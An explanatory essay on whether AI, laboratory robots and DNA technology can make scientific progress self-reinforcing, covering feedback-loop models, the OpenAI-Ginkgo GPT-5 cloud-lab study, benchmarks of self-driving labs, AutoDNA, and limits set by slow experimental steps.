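A long rise in research productivity, with growth speeding up by more than the added effort can explain, would be evidence against the harder-ideas argument. A few years of improvement would not be enough, because such gains can reverse. Research productivity in the United States rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, but by the 2000s it was well below its 1980s level.

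Another weakness of the harder-ideas argument is that it treats research effort as coming from outside, through bigger budgets and more graduates. If AI and robots could build more AI and robots, growth might reinforce itself instead of falling back.

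## Whether the three technologies strengthen one another

AI, robots and DNA technology could supply some of the extra research effort that harder problems demand, if progress in one makes the others better or cheaper. They might each save time on different parts of a project, or their gains might multiply. Either way, growth would reinforce itself only if the results of research also improved the tools that researchers use next.

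### Adding, multiplying and feeding back

A project might need 20 weeks of design and analysis and 10 weeks in the laboratory. Software that does the design and analysis ten times faster saves 18 weeks, and robots that do the laboratory work ten times faster save 9. The savings add up to 27 weeks, but each technology speeds up the project by a larger factor when the other is already in use. Robots alone would cut the project from 30 weeks to 21, making it about 1.4 times as fast. If the software has already cut it to 12 weeks, the same robots cut it to 3, making it four times as fast.

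Gains multiply when one technology reduces the number of rounds and another shortens each round. A project with 40 week-long rounds takes 40 weeks. If a better model halves the number of rounds and robots halve the length of each, the project takes 10 weeks, a fourfold gain.

In both examples the laboratory gets a one-time jump when it installs the software and the robots. If the technologies themselves keep improving, their growth rates roughly add up, so if three factors each improve by 10% a year, their product grows by 33% a year. This growth is fast but steady, and the existing trend already includes some of it, because sequencing, robots and software have all been improving for decades.

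In a feedback loop, each gain helps to cause the next. For example, cheaper DNA synthesis might let a laboratory test more enzymes and use the results to train a better model. The model might then design an enzyme that makes DNA synthesis cheaper still.

### Why published speed-ups do not simply multiply

*Research Acceleration in Self‐Driving Labs* puts the potential gain for the discovery of materials and molecules at 10 to 100 times. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* breaks a projection of that size into four parts:

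- robotics, 2 times
- active learning, in which software picks the most informative next experiments, 5 to 20 times
- process intensification, which gets more reactions or data out of the same equipment, up to 100 times
- continuous running, 2 to 3 times

Multiplying the top figures gives 12,000, which is 120 times the top of the published range. Even with no gain from process intensification, the other three gains multiply to between 20 and 120.

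One reason for the gap is double counting. If a robot does twice a technician's weekly work because it runs overnight, multiplying by another two or three for continuous running would count the nights twice.

Active learning also conflicts with running many tests at once, because the software chooses each test after seeing all the earlier results. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji et al., 2025) explains that the gain from active learning is an acceleration factor, which counts the experiments saved and not the time each one takes. Suppose a chemist needs 1,000 tests of one day each. Active learning might cut the number to 50, a 20-fold gain. A machine that runs 100 tests side by side would finish all 1,000 in ten days, a 100-fold gain. Multiplying the two gains predicts that the job will take half a day, which is impossible because a single test takes a day. In practice, the software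 would have to choose each batch of 100 tests before seeing any of that batch's results. If it needed four batches, the job would take four days, a 250-fold gain instead of a 2,000-fold one.

The usefulness of data may also grow more slowly than the amount collected. Some autonomous laboratories pump chemicals through a tube and measure what comes out. AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs* explains that these laboratories used to wait for the reaction to settle before taking a sample, and that engineers at North Carolina State University have found a faster design. According to Nanowerk (2025), the new technique collects at least ten times as much data. But measurements made moments apart come from very similar conditions, so ten times the data probably contain less than ten times the information.

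Finally, a 100-fold gain in the speed of a reaction does not speed up the preparation before it or the analysis after it. The range of 10 to 100 is therefore more believable than the product of the separate gains, but it is still a projection, and it applies only to work that doesn't have to wait for living cells to grow.

### The OpenAI-Ginkgo study

The project that Jason Kelly of Ginkgo cites in favour of autonomous laboratories is a useful test of feedback, because its product was something that laboratories use. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, where robots carry out experiments that people or software order remotely. They wanted to cut the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, in which researchers break open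 bacteria, add DNA and a mixture of chemicals to the extract, and let it make the protein that the DNA encodes. This lets them try out a protein design without growing cells for it.

In each of six cycles, GPT-5 wrote the recipes, and a checking program rejected any that the robots could not carry out. Robots then dispensed the ingredients into plates with 384 tiny wells, enough for 78 recipes in four copies each, plus controls. The test protein glows green, so an instrument could measure the yield by its brightness. GPT-5 received the results, recorded its interpretation in a laboratory notebook and designed the next plates.

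| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 had no data and relied on what it had learned in training. Staff changed several stock solutions because repeat measurements varied by more than 40% |
| 2 | 32 | GPT-5 had the first results, and suggested extra ingredients |
| 3 | 64 | Staff had bought some of those ingredients. After the round, they changed the DNA and improved the cell extract |
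| 4 | 48 | GPT-5 gained internet access, analysis software, fuller measurements and the paper with the best published recipe |
| 5 | 62 | The approach stayed much the same |
| 6 | 128 | A scoring guide by human experts helped to select the designs |

These six rounds covered 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. The whole project tested about 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates in six months. OpenAI's February announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives the larger figures as those for the six rounds.

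The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe, which came from a 2025 paper by Olsen and colleagues. The new recipe also yielded 27% more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues used the 2025 paper's reported yield and ingredient prices, but did not report running the old recipe beside the new one. Differences between the two laboratories could therefore account for some of the gain, though probably not all of it. If the old recipe's true yield was one standard deviation higher than reported and the new recipe's was one standard deviation lower, the new recipe would still be about 25% cheaper.

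GPT-5's share of the saving is harder to determine. The cost and yield figures imply that the cost of a litre of reaction mixture fell from $1,676 to about $1,283. Roughly five-sixths of that drop came from using less cell extract and less DNA, whose amounts Ginkgo's standard protocol fixed. GPT-5 found cheaper mixtures of the other ingredients that, with help from the improved extract, produced more protein from the smaller amounts of extract and DNA. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5's tools, the DNA, the extract and the available information had all changed, so nobody can separate their effects. The study also did not compare GPT-5 with a human team or a simpler search program using the same robots.

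There is some evidence that the model's knowledge of chemistry mattered. GPT-5 had suggested several of the ingredients behind the Olsen paper's savings, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA, before it received the paper. Only two of its 480 plates had serious design errors.

People did more than the word "autonomous" implies. They wrote all the robots' protocols, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also tested the best recipes by hand in small tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. The same recipe yielded about a tenth as much protein in the robots' 384-well plates, where less oxygen reaches the mixture. Another recipe, at $430 a gram, did much better in the plates, with almost three times the published yield, although its results varied widely between replicates.

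OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one cell-free system, and that the work needed human oversight. The team also tried one of the leading recipes on twelve other proteins. A standard laboratory test clearly showed six of them, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

### What a cheaper reagent is worth

A cheaper protein mixture makes later protein experiments cheaper, so the study's result is a real link in a feedback loop. The link is stronger when reagents, the chemicals and biological materials used up in an experiment, make up more of the experiment's cost. Kelly told Sequoia Capital that reagents account for less than 5% of research spending today, with nearly all the rest going on people, space and other overheads, but that reagents could account for 90% in a robotic laboratory.

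On Kelly's figures, an ordinary laboratory spends $5 of every $100 of an experiment's budget on reagents, so a 40% cut in their price saves $2. A robotic laboratory spends $90 of every $100 on reagents, so the same cut saves $36 and lets it run 56% more experiments on the same budget. Automation makes the saving from cheaper reagents 18 times as large, a good example of two technologies strengthening each other.

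Both shares come from a man who sells robotic laboratories and hopes to sell reagents for them. The calculation also assumes that every reagent gets 40% cheaper, but many experiments use no cell-free mixture. The 90% share looks optimistic because part of today's overhead pays for regulatory work and for scientists to decide what to study, and robots do not remove those costs. If reagents came to 30% of the cost, the saving would be 12%.

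The saving also happens only once, and the next one may be smaller. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the Olsen recipe, so the protein would have cost only about 9% less even if all the other ingredients had been free. Further large savings will have to come from higher yields, or from cheaper extract and DNA.

### The condition for self-reinforcing growth

Economists often describe this kind of problem with a simple equation. Let A be the quality of the tools, such as the number of experiments that a dollar buys, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving them. The speed of improvement is

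dA/dt = k R^λ A^φ

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how the present level of the tools affects the next improvement. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep up a constant percentage growth rate. If it is less than 1, each further percentage gain is harder than the last.

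Better tools create feedback if they also increase research effort, so that R grows as A^β. Substituting this into the equation makes dA/dt proportional to A^(λβ + φ). This exponent corresponds to r in Ord's equation, so growth reinforces itself only if λβ + φ is greater than 1.

The condition is much easier to meet in some fields than in others. Bloom and colleagues' figures for computer chips fit a λ of 1 and a φ of about 0.81, so β would have to exceed 0.19. Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip would then have to raise research effort by more than 14%. Chip sales paid for much of the industry's growing research budget, so a loop of about this strength may be partly why Moore's law held for so long. Research effort on seeds rose 23-fold in 40 years while crop yields grew by about 1.5% a year, so β would have to exceed about 5. Each doubling of yields would have to multiply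 research effort almost 40-fold, which no plausible loop could do.

Tools for biology might be more like chips than seeds, and DNA sequencing has improved as fast as chips or faster. But to tell whether the condition holds, we would need to know how much a better laboratory tool speeds up the next improvement to laboratory tools, and few people have measured that.

The table shows the same thing without calculus, as a series of rounds. The first round always doubles a tool's performance. The cases differ in the size of each later gain relative to the one before, measured on a log scale, where every doubling counts as one step.

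| Rounds completed | Each gain half the last | Each gain 90% of the last | Equal gains | Each gain 110% of the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 8 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 17 | 32 | 69 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 91 | 1,024 | about 63,000 |
| Limit | 4 | 1,024 | none | none |

If each gain is half the last, the gains measured in doublings are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to two. The tool therefore never becomes more than four times as good, however many rounds the laboratory runs. This is feedback, because each round builds on the one before, but it is far too weak to cause lasting acceleration. If the gains shrink by only 10% a round, the limit is so high that a laboratory might take years to notice it.

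After two rounds the last three columns range from 3.7 to 4.3, a difference that ordinary experimental error could easily hide. A single impressive project is therefore weak evidence of whether a loop is accelerating. The length of a round also matters. In the OpenAI-Ginkgo study, most reactions ran for about 20 hours, but the six rounds took six months. Most of that time was not spent waiting for a reaction to finish, so better organisation could probably shorten the rounds a lot.

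### Whether new data improve biological models

The most promising feedback loop in biology is between experiments and foundation models. These models learn general patterns from very large collections of protein sequences, genomes or cell measurements, and researchers then adapt them to particular tasks. The loop works if experiments improve the model and the improved model leads to better experiments, ideally for the next project as well as the current one.

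The OpenAI-Ginkgo project closed only part of this loop. GPT-5 read each round's results as data files, which helped it write better recipes, but the next project would start with the same model. Smith and colleagues say the laboratory could generate enough data for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Kelly told Sequoia Capital that the results could in theory teach a model to be a better scientist, but that he did not yet know how this would work out.

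The evidence is strongest for proteins. According to *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review of what these models have learned, protein models can predict the effects of mutations without training on measurements of mutants. One such model, ESM3, generated a fluorescent protein very unlike any known natural one. According to the same review, the models have learned statistical patterns, not the physical forces that make a protein fold. This matters for the loop because such a model is likely to need new data whenever researchers move to an unfamiliar kind of protein.

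*ProTEUS* (2026) comes closest to testing the loop directly. Its model predicts how mutations will change a protein, and the researchers used those predictions to choose which variants to make next. They found, as others had, that collecting more experimental data during the search led to better performance. They tested two enzymes in the laboratory and describe the evidence as preliminary. Earlier methods could find useful single mutations from few measurements, but they used data less efficiently when several mutations affected one another, and those combinations often produce the larger improvements.

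New data improve protein models, but the feedback condition depends on how much. Suppose that doubling the data makes 10% more of a model's designs succeed, and that every such gain increases research effort by the same percentage. Then λβ is only about 0.14. Even with the chip industry's φ of 0.81, the total would be 0.95, just short of the threshold.

The improvement may also not carry over to other problems. *An Active Learning Framework for Data-Efficient, Human-in-the-Loop Enzyme Function Prediction* (2026) notes that active learning in biology is best established for small changes to a known protein, where robots can screen many variants quickly. A laboratory that has thoroughly studied close variants of one enzyme may know little about the next enzyme. In that case, gains shrink over the course of each project, and the next project starts again near the beginning.

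A fair test would give a model data from the early rounds of a long laboratory evolution experiment and have it find the most successful variants of later rounds. *TadA-Bench* (2026) provides the data for such a test, with sequences from 31 rounds of evolving TadA, an enzyme that gene editors use to change single letters of DNA. A model that let biologists skip some of those rounds would help them build better editing tools, which could in turn produce more data.

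For whole cells, the loop is much less complete. *AI for Biologists* describes researchers using Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells, to simulate deleting genes and identify possible treatment targets for a heart-muscle disease. Laboratory experiments then supported some of these targets. This shows that a cell model can be used to select useful experiments. To close the loop, the results would also have to improve the model's selection of the next ones.

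Genome models such as the Arc Institute's Evo 2 are intended for a still harder problem, designing long stretches of DNA. Kelly told Sequoia Capital that people are still very bad at programming cells, and that Ginkgo had stopped working on AI for biological design to focus on making experiments cheaper. He considers design a scientific problem with unpredictable progress, and automation an engineering problem that steady work will solve. This view suits his business, but a company with years of experience in both design and automation still doubted that it could close the loop between them itself.

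### Feedback within AI research

A loop is much easier to close in AI research, because the tool and the product are the same kind of thing and most tests run on computers. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computing power, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of this loop by multiplying three numbers, and growth can reinforce itself only if the result is more than 1.

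The first number is the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They take both to be tripling every year, so the return is 1. The second is the gain in capability from better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score, and estimate that it rises by 6.5 points whenever algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. The third, and least certain, is how much each extra point adds to research effort. It has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for the product of the three to exceed 1.

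Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a survey in which technical workers reported that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and a twofold gain would be just over 4% a point.

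On these numbers, AI research is not yet accelerating by itself, but the conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using it in their formula, with everything else the same, lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9% figure but still above the 4% figure. In a note for METR, two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

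The effect of each extra point is also probably growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. A company would be unlikely to do that unless it found the agents useful, but heavy use doesn't show how much they contribute to new discoveries.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". One cause is a limit on how much improvement is possible. Software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Another cause is that AI uses up the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to apple-picking robots, and their contributions so far to the fruit on the low branches.

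METR has looked for this pattern in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, an average of about 4% each. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that failed. When it gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, they made only small contributions. This was a hard test because the starting point was already highly optimised, but AI would have to succeed at such tests repeatedly for a loop to keep accelerating.

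Revenue can also create a feedback loop, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computing power and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one through algorithms, and they point out that investors, not customers, still provide most of the money that AI companies spend. Biology could have a similar loop if sales of new medicines or enzymes paid for more robots. It would be slower still, because a product has to reach the market before it earns anything.

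Suppose that AI research does begin to accelerate by itself. The effect on biology would depend on how much of the work AI can improve. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for an AI system with two necessary parts whose costs add up, and it applies equally well to a biology project:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A₁ could be the productivity of laboratory work and A₂ that of design and analysis. If the two start out equal and only A₂ improves, A can at most double, even if design and analysis become instant and free. To exceed that limit, AI must also make experiments cheaper or faster, or reduce the number needed.

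## How much autonomous laboratories speed up experiments

Researchers have much more careful measurements of how many experiments autonomous laboratories save than of how much time they save. The evidence is good for problems where each attempt can be scored with a single number, such as finding the best recipe for a material, but much weaker for discoveries that nobody could specify in advance.

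### How the software chooses

Suppose a chemist wants to increase the yield of a reaction by adjusting the temperature and the amounts of three ingredients. The laboratory usually starts by testing a few recipes at random. Software then fits a model, often a Gaussian process, to the results. The model predicts the yield of every untested recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty is smallest near recipes the laboratory has already tested.

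The software now has to decide between exploiting and exploring. If it always exploits, by testing the recipe with the highest predicted yield, it can get stuck near a mediocre one. If it always explores, by testing where it knows least, it wastes experiments on poor recipes. A common way to balance the two is to score each recipe by its expected improvement, the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, where a recipe that fails to beat it counts as zero:

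expected improvement = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ

Here b is the best yield so far, μ is the predicted yield and σ is the uncertainty. φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the share of its area to the left of z.

If the best yield so far is 70%, the software might choose between a safe recipe, with a predicted yield of 72% and an uncertainty of 1 point, and a risky one, with a predicted yield of 65% and an uncertainty of 12 points. It scores each recipe by its expected gain over 70%, counting any shortfall as zero. The safe recipe scores 2.0 points and the risky one 2.7, so the robots make the risky one, even though it has only about a one in three chance of beating 70%. If it fails, the uncertainty around it shrinks, and the software may well choose the safe recipe next. Researchers call this method Bayesian optimisation.

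*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests an autonomous laboratory on a very simple problem. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to match a target colour, and checked each mixture by measuring how much light it absorbed at three wavelengths. Each run of 48 mixtures took about four hours. The first 12 mixtures were random, and a Bayesian optimiser chose the other 36. The system matched one target after 21 mixtures and another after 34. It never matched the third, apparently because the optimiser settled too early on a narrow range of reds.

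The team then gave the same three targets to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 without telling it that the problem was about colour. The model needed 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. On each of the first two targets it used 11 fewer than the optimiser, which is almost exactly the number of random mixtures the optimiser started with. The language model started more sensibly, with an equal mixture and then each liquid by itself. This could explain most of its lead on those two targets, but not its result on the third. Each method was run only once per target, so luck may also have affected the results.

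### Acceleration and enhancement

Adesiji and Brown define two measures of how much such software helps. Both compare it with a reference method, such as choosing recipes at random:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs to reach a given result ÷ experiments the software needs

enhancement factor = best result with the software ÷ best result with the reference method, after the same number of experiments

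An invented example shows how they differ.

| Experiments so far | Best yield, random choice | Best yield, software |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 60% |
| 20 | 55% | 72% |
| 40 | 60% | 78% |
| 120 | 72% | 80% |

Random choice takes 120 experiments to reach a yield of 72%, while the software takes 20, so the acceleration factor is 6. If a yield of 60% is enough for the chemist, random choice takes 40 experiments and the software takes 10, so the factor is only 4. After 20 experiments, the software has reached 72% and random choice 55%, so the enhancement factor is about 1.3. It falls to 1.1 after 120 experiments. The same software can therefore be described as six times faster or 30% better, depending on the measure.

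The enhancement factor also has an upper limit, which is the best possible result divided by the result of a typical recipe. If a typical recipe yields 40% and the best possible one yields 80%, no software can achieve a factor above 2. This limit helps explain why published values range from about 1.1 to 23. A low value may mean only that most recipes were already good.

### A median of six

For their August 2025 review, *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, Adesiji and Brown searched a database of scientific papers for "self-driving lab" and found 111 studies. Only about 40% had measured performance against a reference method. The review covers 42 studies with 63 such comparisons, mostly in chemistry and materials science and usually against random sampling. The acceleration factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

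The speedup tends to rise with the number of variables. For example, a recipe might work only if the amount of every ingredient falls in the right fifth of its range. With one ingredient, a random recipe has a one in five chance of working, and about three tries give an even chance of success. With four ingredients, the chance is 1 in 625, and an even chance of success takes about 433 tries. The number of tries rises much less steeply for software that learns from near misses.

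The enhancement factor usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 for a problem with four variables. After that, the software's advantage over random choice shrinks, because random choice eventually finds good recipes too. The software is therefore most useful to laboratories that can't run many experiments.

The median of 6 conceals big differences in the quality of the evidence. The review lists 33 acceleration factors, which fall into three groups:

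| Type of comparison | Number | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods ran physical experiments | 7 | 18 | 2.5 to 56 |
| Replay of old experimental data | 19 | 5 | 1.3 to 100 |
| Computer simulation | 7 | 7.4 | 1.3 to 25 |

In a replay, the software chooses from experiments that someone has already done and looks up the results. One team replayed searches through 2,121 catalysts and found that software needed up to 20 times fewer experiments than random choice. Replays leave out some of the difficulties of laboratory work, such as noisy measurements. In simulations by Adesiji and Brown, more noise sharply increased the number of experiments needed on the most complex problems.

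Physical experiments have a higher median speedup than replays, so replays don't seem to exaggerate the gain. But seven comparisons are very few, and the two largest factors among them are not robust. The factor of 56 comes from a search for tougher mechanical structures, and it falls to 18 if the target is instead the best structure found by testing an evenly spaced grid of designs.

The next largest speed-up, a factor of 37.5, comes from a search for brighter quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals. The team made 150 samples spread evenly across the possible recipes, and the software then beat the best of them within four rounds. The factor appears to be 150 divided by 4, but the software had learned from those 150 samples, and including them in its total removes almost all of the speed-up.

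### Six times faster than whom?

Random sampling is a good baseline because any laboratory can reproduce it, but no competent chemist chooses experiments that way. If random sampling needed 120 experiments to reach a result, a skilled chemist 30 and the software 20, the software would need one-sixth as many experiments as random sampling but two-thirds as many as the chemist. None of the seven physical comparisons included a scientist choosing the experiments.

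The few comparisons with people have had mixed results. In a simulated search for the best temperature for making a material, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed 10, an acceleration factor of 1.3. The experts had only one variable to adjust, so they had little opportunity to make mistakes.

Shields and colleagues used existing data on a chemical reaction to compare 50 expert chemists with 50 runs of a Bayesian optimiser on a problem with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimiser was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

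People can also do worse than chance. In one search for battery electrolytes listed in the review, a human appears to have needed 1.3 times as many experiments as random sampling. The software was six times faster than random sampling on the same problem, so it would have been about eight times faster than that human. A sixfold speedup over random sampling is therefore a poor guide to the speedup over a scientist, which could be much lower or somewhat higher.

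Even a true sixfold saving would be a one-off gain for each laboratory. If a whole field adopted the software gradually over a decade, the number of experiments it needed for a given result would fall by about 16% a year, equivalent to a 20% annual rise in what each experiment achieves. After that decade, the gains would stop unless the software kept improving. Claude's results with the dyes suggest that it may well improve, but a search that already takes only 20 experiments can become at most 20 times shorter.

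### Better recipes and busier machines

Closed loops of this kind predate the current excitement. According to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a review of the field, Ross King's group described the design of the robot scientist Adam in 2004 and its first discoveries in 2009, and people later confirmed the discoveries by hand. King also built a successor, Eve, which followed in 2015. Eve looked for early drug candidates, using statistics to choose which compounds to test instead of screening them all, and found that an anticancer compound might also work against malaria.

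King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that the machines Adam and Eve started separate traditions. He sees Adam as the ancestor of what he calls AI scientists, which form and revise hypotheses, and Eve as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories, which search efficiently for whatever scores best on a test. Most of the measured speed-ups come from Eve's tradition.

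One of the most impressive speedups came in a search for a catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the search took 5 weeks, compared with an estimated 60 by conventional methods. Robots made metal alloy powders, and a test rig measured 30 catalysts in two hours. A model then learned which compositions worked. The researchers could see how the model used each property of a catalyst, and could correct the model where it conflicted with their knowledge of chemistry.

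The twelvefold speed-up is calculated against a 60-week search that nobody carried out. If that search would have taken 30 weeks, the speed-up would be sixfold. The figure also combines the effects of robots, parallel testing, machine learning and human expertise, and Huerta and colleagues give most of the credit to the combination of machine learning and human expertise. Edward Sargent, whose group did the work, is an author of both the original study and this account of it.

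AutoDNA is a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University for making, copying and reading DNA. Six AI agents share the work of searching the literature, planning procedures, suggesting improvements, tracking reagents, writing code for the instruments, and running and checking the experiments. The results appeared in *Nature* in November 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), the laboratory ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster, and people only had to restock reagents and service the machines.

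The published 3.2-fold speedup is probably relative to the same machines doing one job at a time, not to a human team. An earlier version of the paper, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports two gains measured this way. When AutoDNA merged several similar procedures, they took 399 minutes together, compared with 1,435 minutes one after another, a 3.6-fold gain. When three users asked for unrelated experiments, better scheduling cut the total from 473 minutes to 304, a gain of about 1.6-fold. A scientist with only one procedure to run would gain nothing from this kind of speedup.

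AutoDNA's agents also improved a method of building DNA with enzymes, one letter at a time. Over several rounds, they changed the washing solution, added a detergent-like chemical, and raised the concentrations of cobalt, the enzyme and the DNA letters. The share of strands that correctly gained each new letter rose from 93% to 98%. The agents then tried to shorten the reaction, but stopped when the yield fell. They chose which variables to adjust, whereas an ordinary optimiser has to be given them.

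In a final test of the method, the yield was 97.7% per letter, about what human experts had achieved. At that rate, only about 10% of strands 100 letters long would be complete. Wu and colleagues do not report how long the experts had needed, so it is unclear whether the agents were faster.

AutoDNA's longest demonstration may matter more for the future of autonomous laboratories. It stored a 46-byte sentence in DNA and read it back correctly, which took 163 hours, 25 instruments and 9,365 machine steps. The published version took 11,382 steps, according to *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026). This is a very slow way to store a sentence, but it is good evidence of reliability. If each of the 9,365 steps had even a 0.1% chance of ruining the experiment, the chance of finishing would be less than one in 10,000. Laboratories can't run unattended for a week until their machines are at least this reliable.

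These projects show that autonomous laboratories can find recipes that match or beat the best published ones, as Smith and colleagues did in the OpenAI-Ginkgo study. None of the projects timed an autonomous laboratory against a skilled team with the same goal and budget. That test would be expensive but much more informative than another comparison with random choice.

### AI advice without robots

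In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the best-designed experiment on AI in a physical laboratory, a randomised trial that involved no robots. Some of the 153 novices could use mid-2025 language models while they did laboratory work. Access to the models made no significant difference on the trial's primary measure.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a company's account of its own project, but the result doesn't prove that the models were useless. If one in twenty novices would succeed without AI, a trial of this size would be likely to detect a difference only if the models raised that to about one in five. It could easily miss even a tripling of the success rate.

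The result is also weak evidence about experts, who can tell good advice from bad, and about the much more capable models released since. It does suggest that not knowing what to do was only part of the novices' difficulty. Someone who has never handled cells can follow correct instructions and still kill the cells. Robots could remove that obstacle where they can do the handling, so a language model that directs robots might help much more than one that advises beginners.

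### From better recipes to discoveries

An acceleration factor requires a target that both methods being compared can reach. Researchers can count the experiments needed to reach a 90% yield, but not those needed to find the next CRISPR, because nobody knows in advance what the target is. Claims about discovery therefore rely on judgement, and much can go wrong, as the A-Lab in Berkeley shows.

The A-Lab is an autonomous laboratory that mixes powders, bakes them and examines the products with X-rays. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials by itself within days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected.

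The dispute was over whether the A-Lab had made new materials, not how fast its robots worked. To show that a material is new, researchers must identify what they have made and establish that nobody has made it before. If software gets either step wrong, faster robots only produce more doubtful claims for people to check. Scientific American reports that the A-Lab now works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but cites no study. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the work may stop until a graduate student logs in remotely.

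A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden provides better evidence that machines can contribute to discovery. King is the senior author of the study, and the system continues Adam's approach with newer tools. According to *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* in The Brighter Side of News, the team assembled about 60,000 facts about yeast in a form software could reason with. A program searched these facts for logical rules, which the team combined with chemical measurements of yeast cells to produce 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The researchers chose hypotheses about five of the amino acids to test. A language model designed the experiments, and robots did most of the handling.

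Many of the predictions failed. For instance, the amino acid arginine didn't protect yeast from lithium, and glutamate didn't protect it from formic acid as predicted. In the formic acid case, the software analysed the chemical changes inside the cells and suggested another compound, aminoadipate, which improved growth by about 7% for each extra millimole per litre. The researchers say nobody had shown this effect before.

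This discovery is small but real, and it came from a failed prediction, as it might have for a good scientist. Software also checked new hypotheses against earlier results. It gave low priority to one about proline because the laboratory had already used proline as a control, and those measurements contradicted the hypothesis. But people set the limits of the research and still had to carry sample plates between machines.

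About 17 years after Adam's first discoveries, King was still working on yeast and still needed people to help the robots. The new system can form hypotheses about a much wider range of chemistry than Adam could, but its findings are still modest facts about a very well-studied organism. Two projects can't establish a trend, but they give no sign of a sudden break in what such machines discover. King is more optimistic and thinks the field is ahead of schedule for its goal of automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050.

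Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, a startup that builds AI for scientific reasoning, doubts that more experiments will be enough. He told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence, and that brute force produces a slightly better drug but not the next breakthrough. Amodei holds a similar view, and both have products to sell. If Beam is right, we can infer very little about how often major discoveries will occur from an acceleration factor of 6 or even 60 in optimisation.

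Faster experiments might still help discovery indirectly. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, says that scientists who wait three months for an answer lose interest in the question, while those who get quick answers stay engaged and ask different questions. This effect is plausible but would be hard to measure, and no acceleration factor includes it.

For narrow optimisation, the evidence supports the claim that autonomous laboratories need fewer experiments to reach a result. Choosing experiments at random often takes several times as many, but the size of the saving compared with experts' choices is uncertain. For open-ended discovery, the Chalmers system and Adam show that machines can find new facts, but nobody has shown that they find important ones more often than people with similar resources. Michael Witherell, who directs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, wants to show that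 AI can double the pace of science, a more modest goal than the A-Lab's hundredfold speed might suggest.

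## How far the slowest steps limit a whole project

Speeding up one step of a project saves, at most, the time that step used to take. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Konstantin Hebenstreit and colleagues at the Medical University of Vienna try to estimate what this means for biomedical research. They divide a project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the paper in a journal. They class only running experiments as physical. The other eight tasks are cognitive, meaning they mostly involve handling information and making decisions.

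### Factors of 2, 25 and 100

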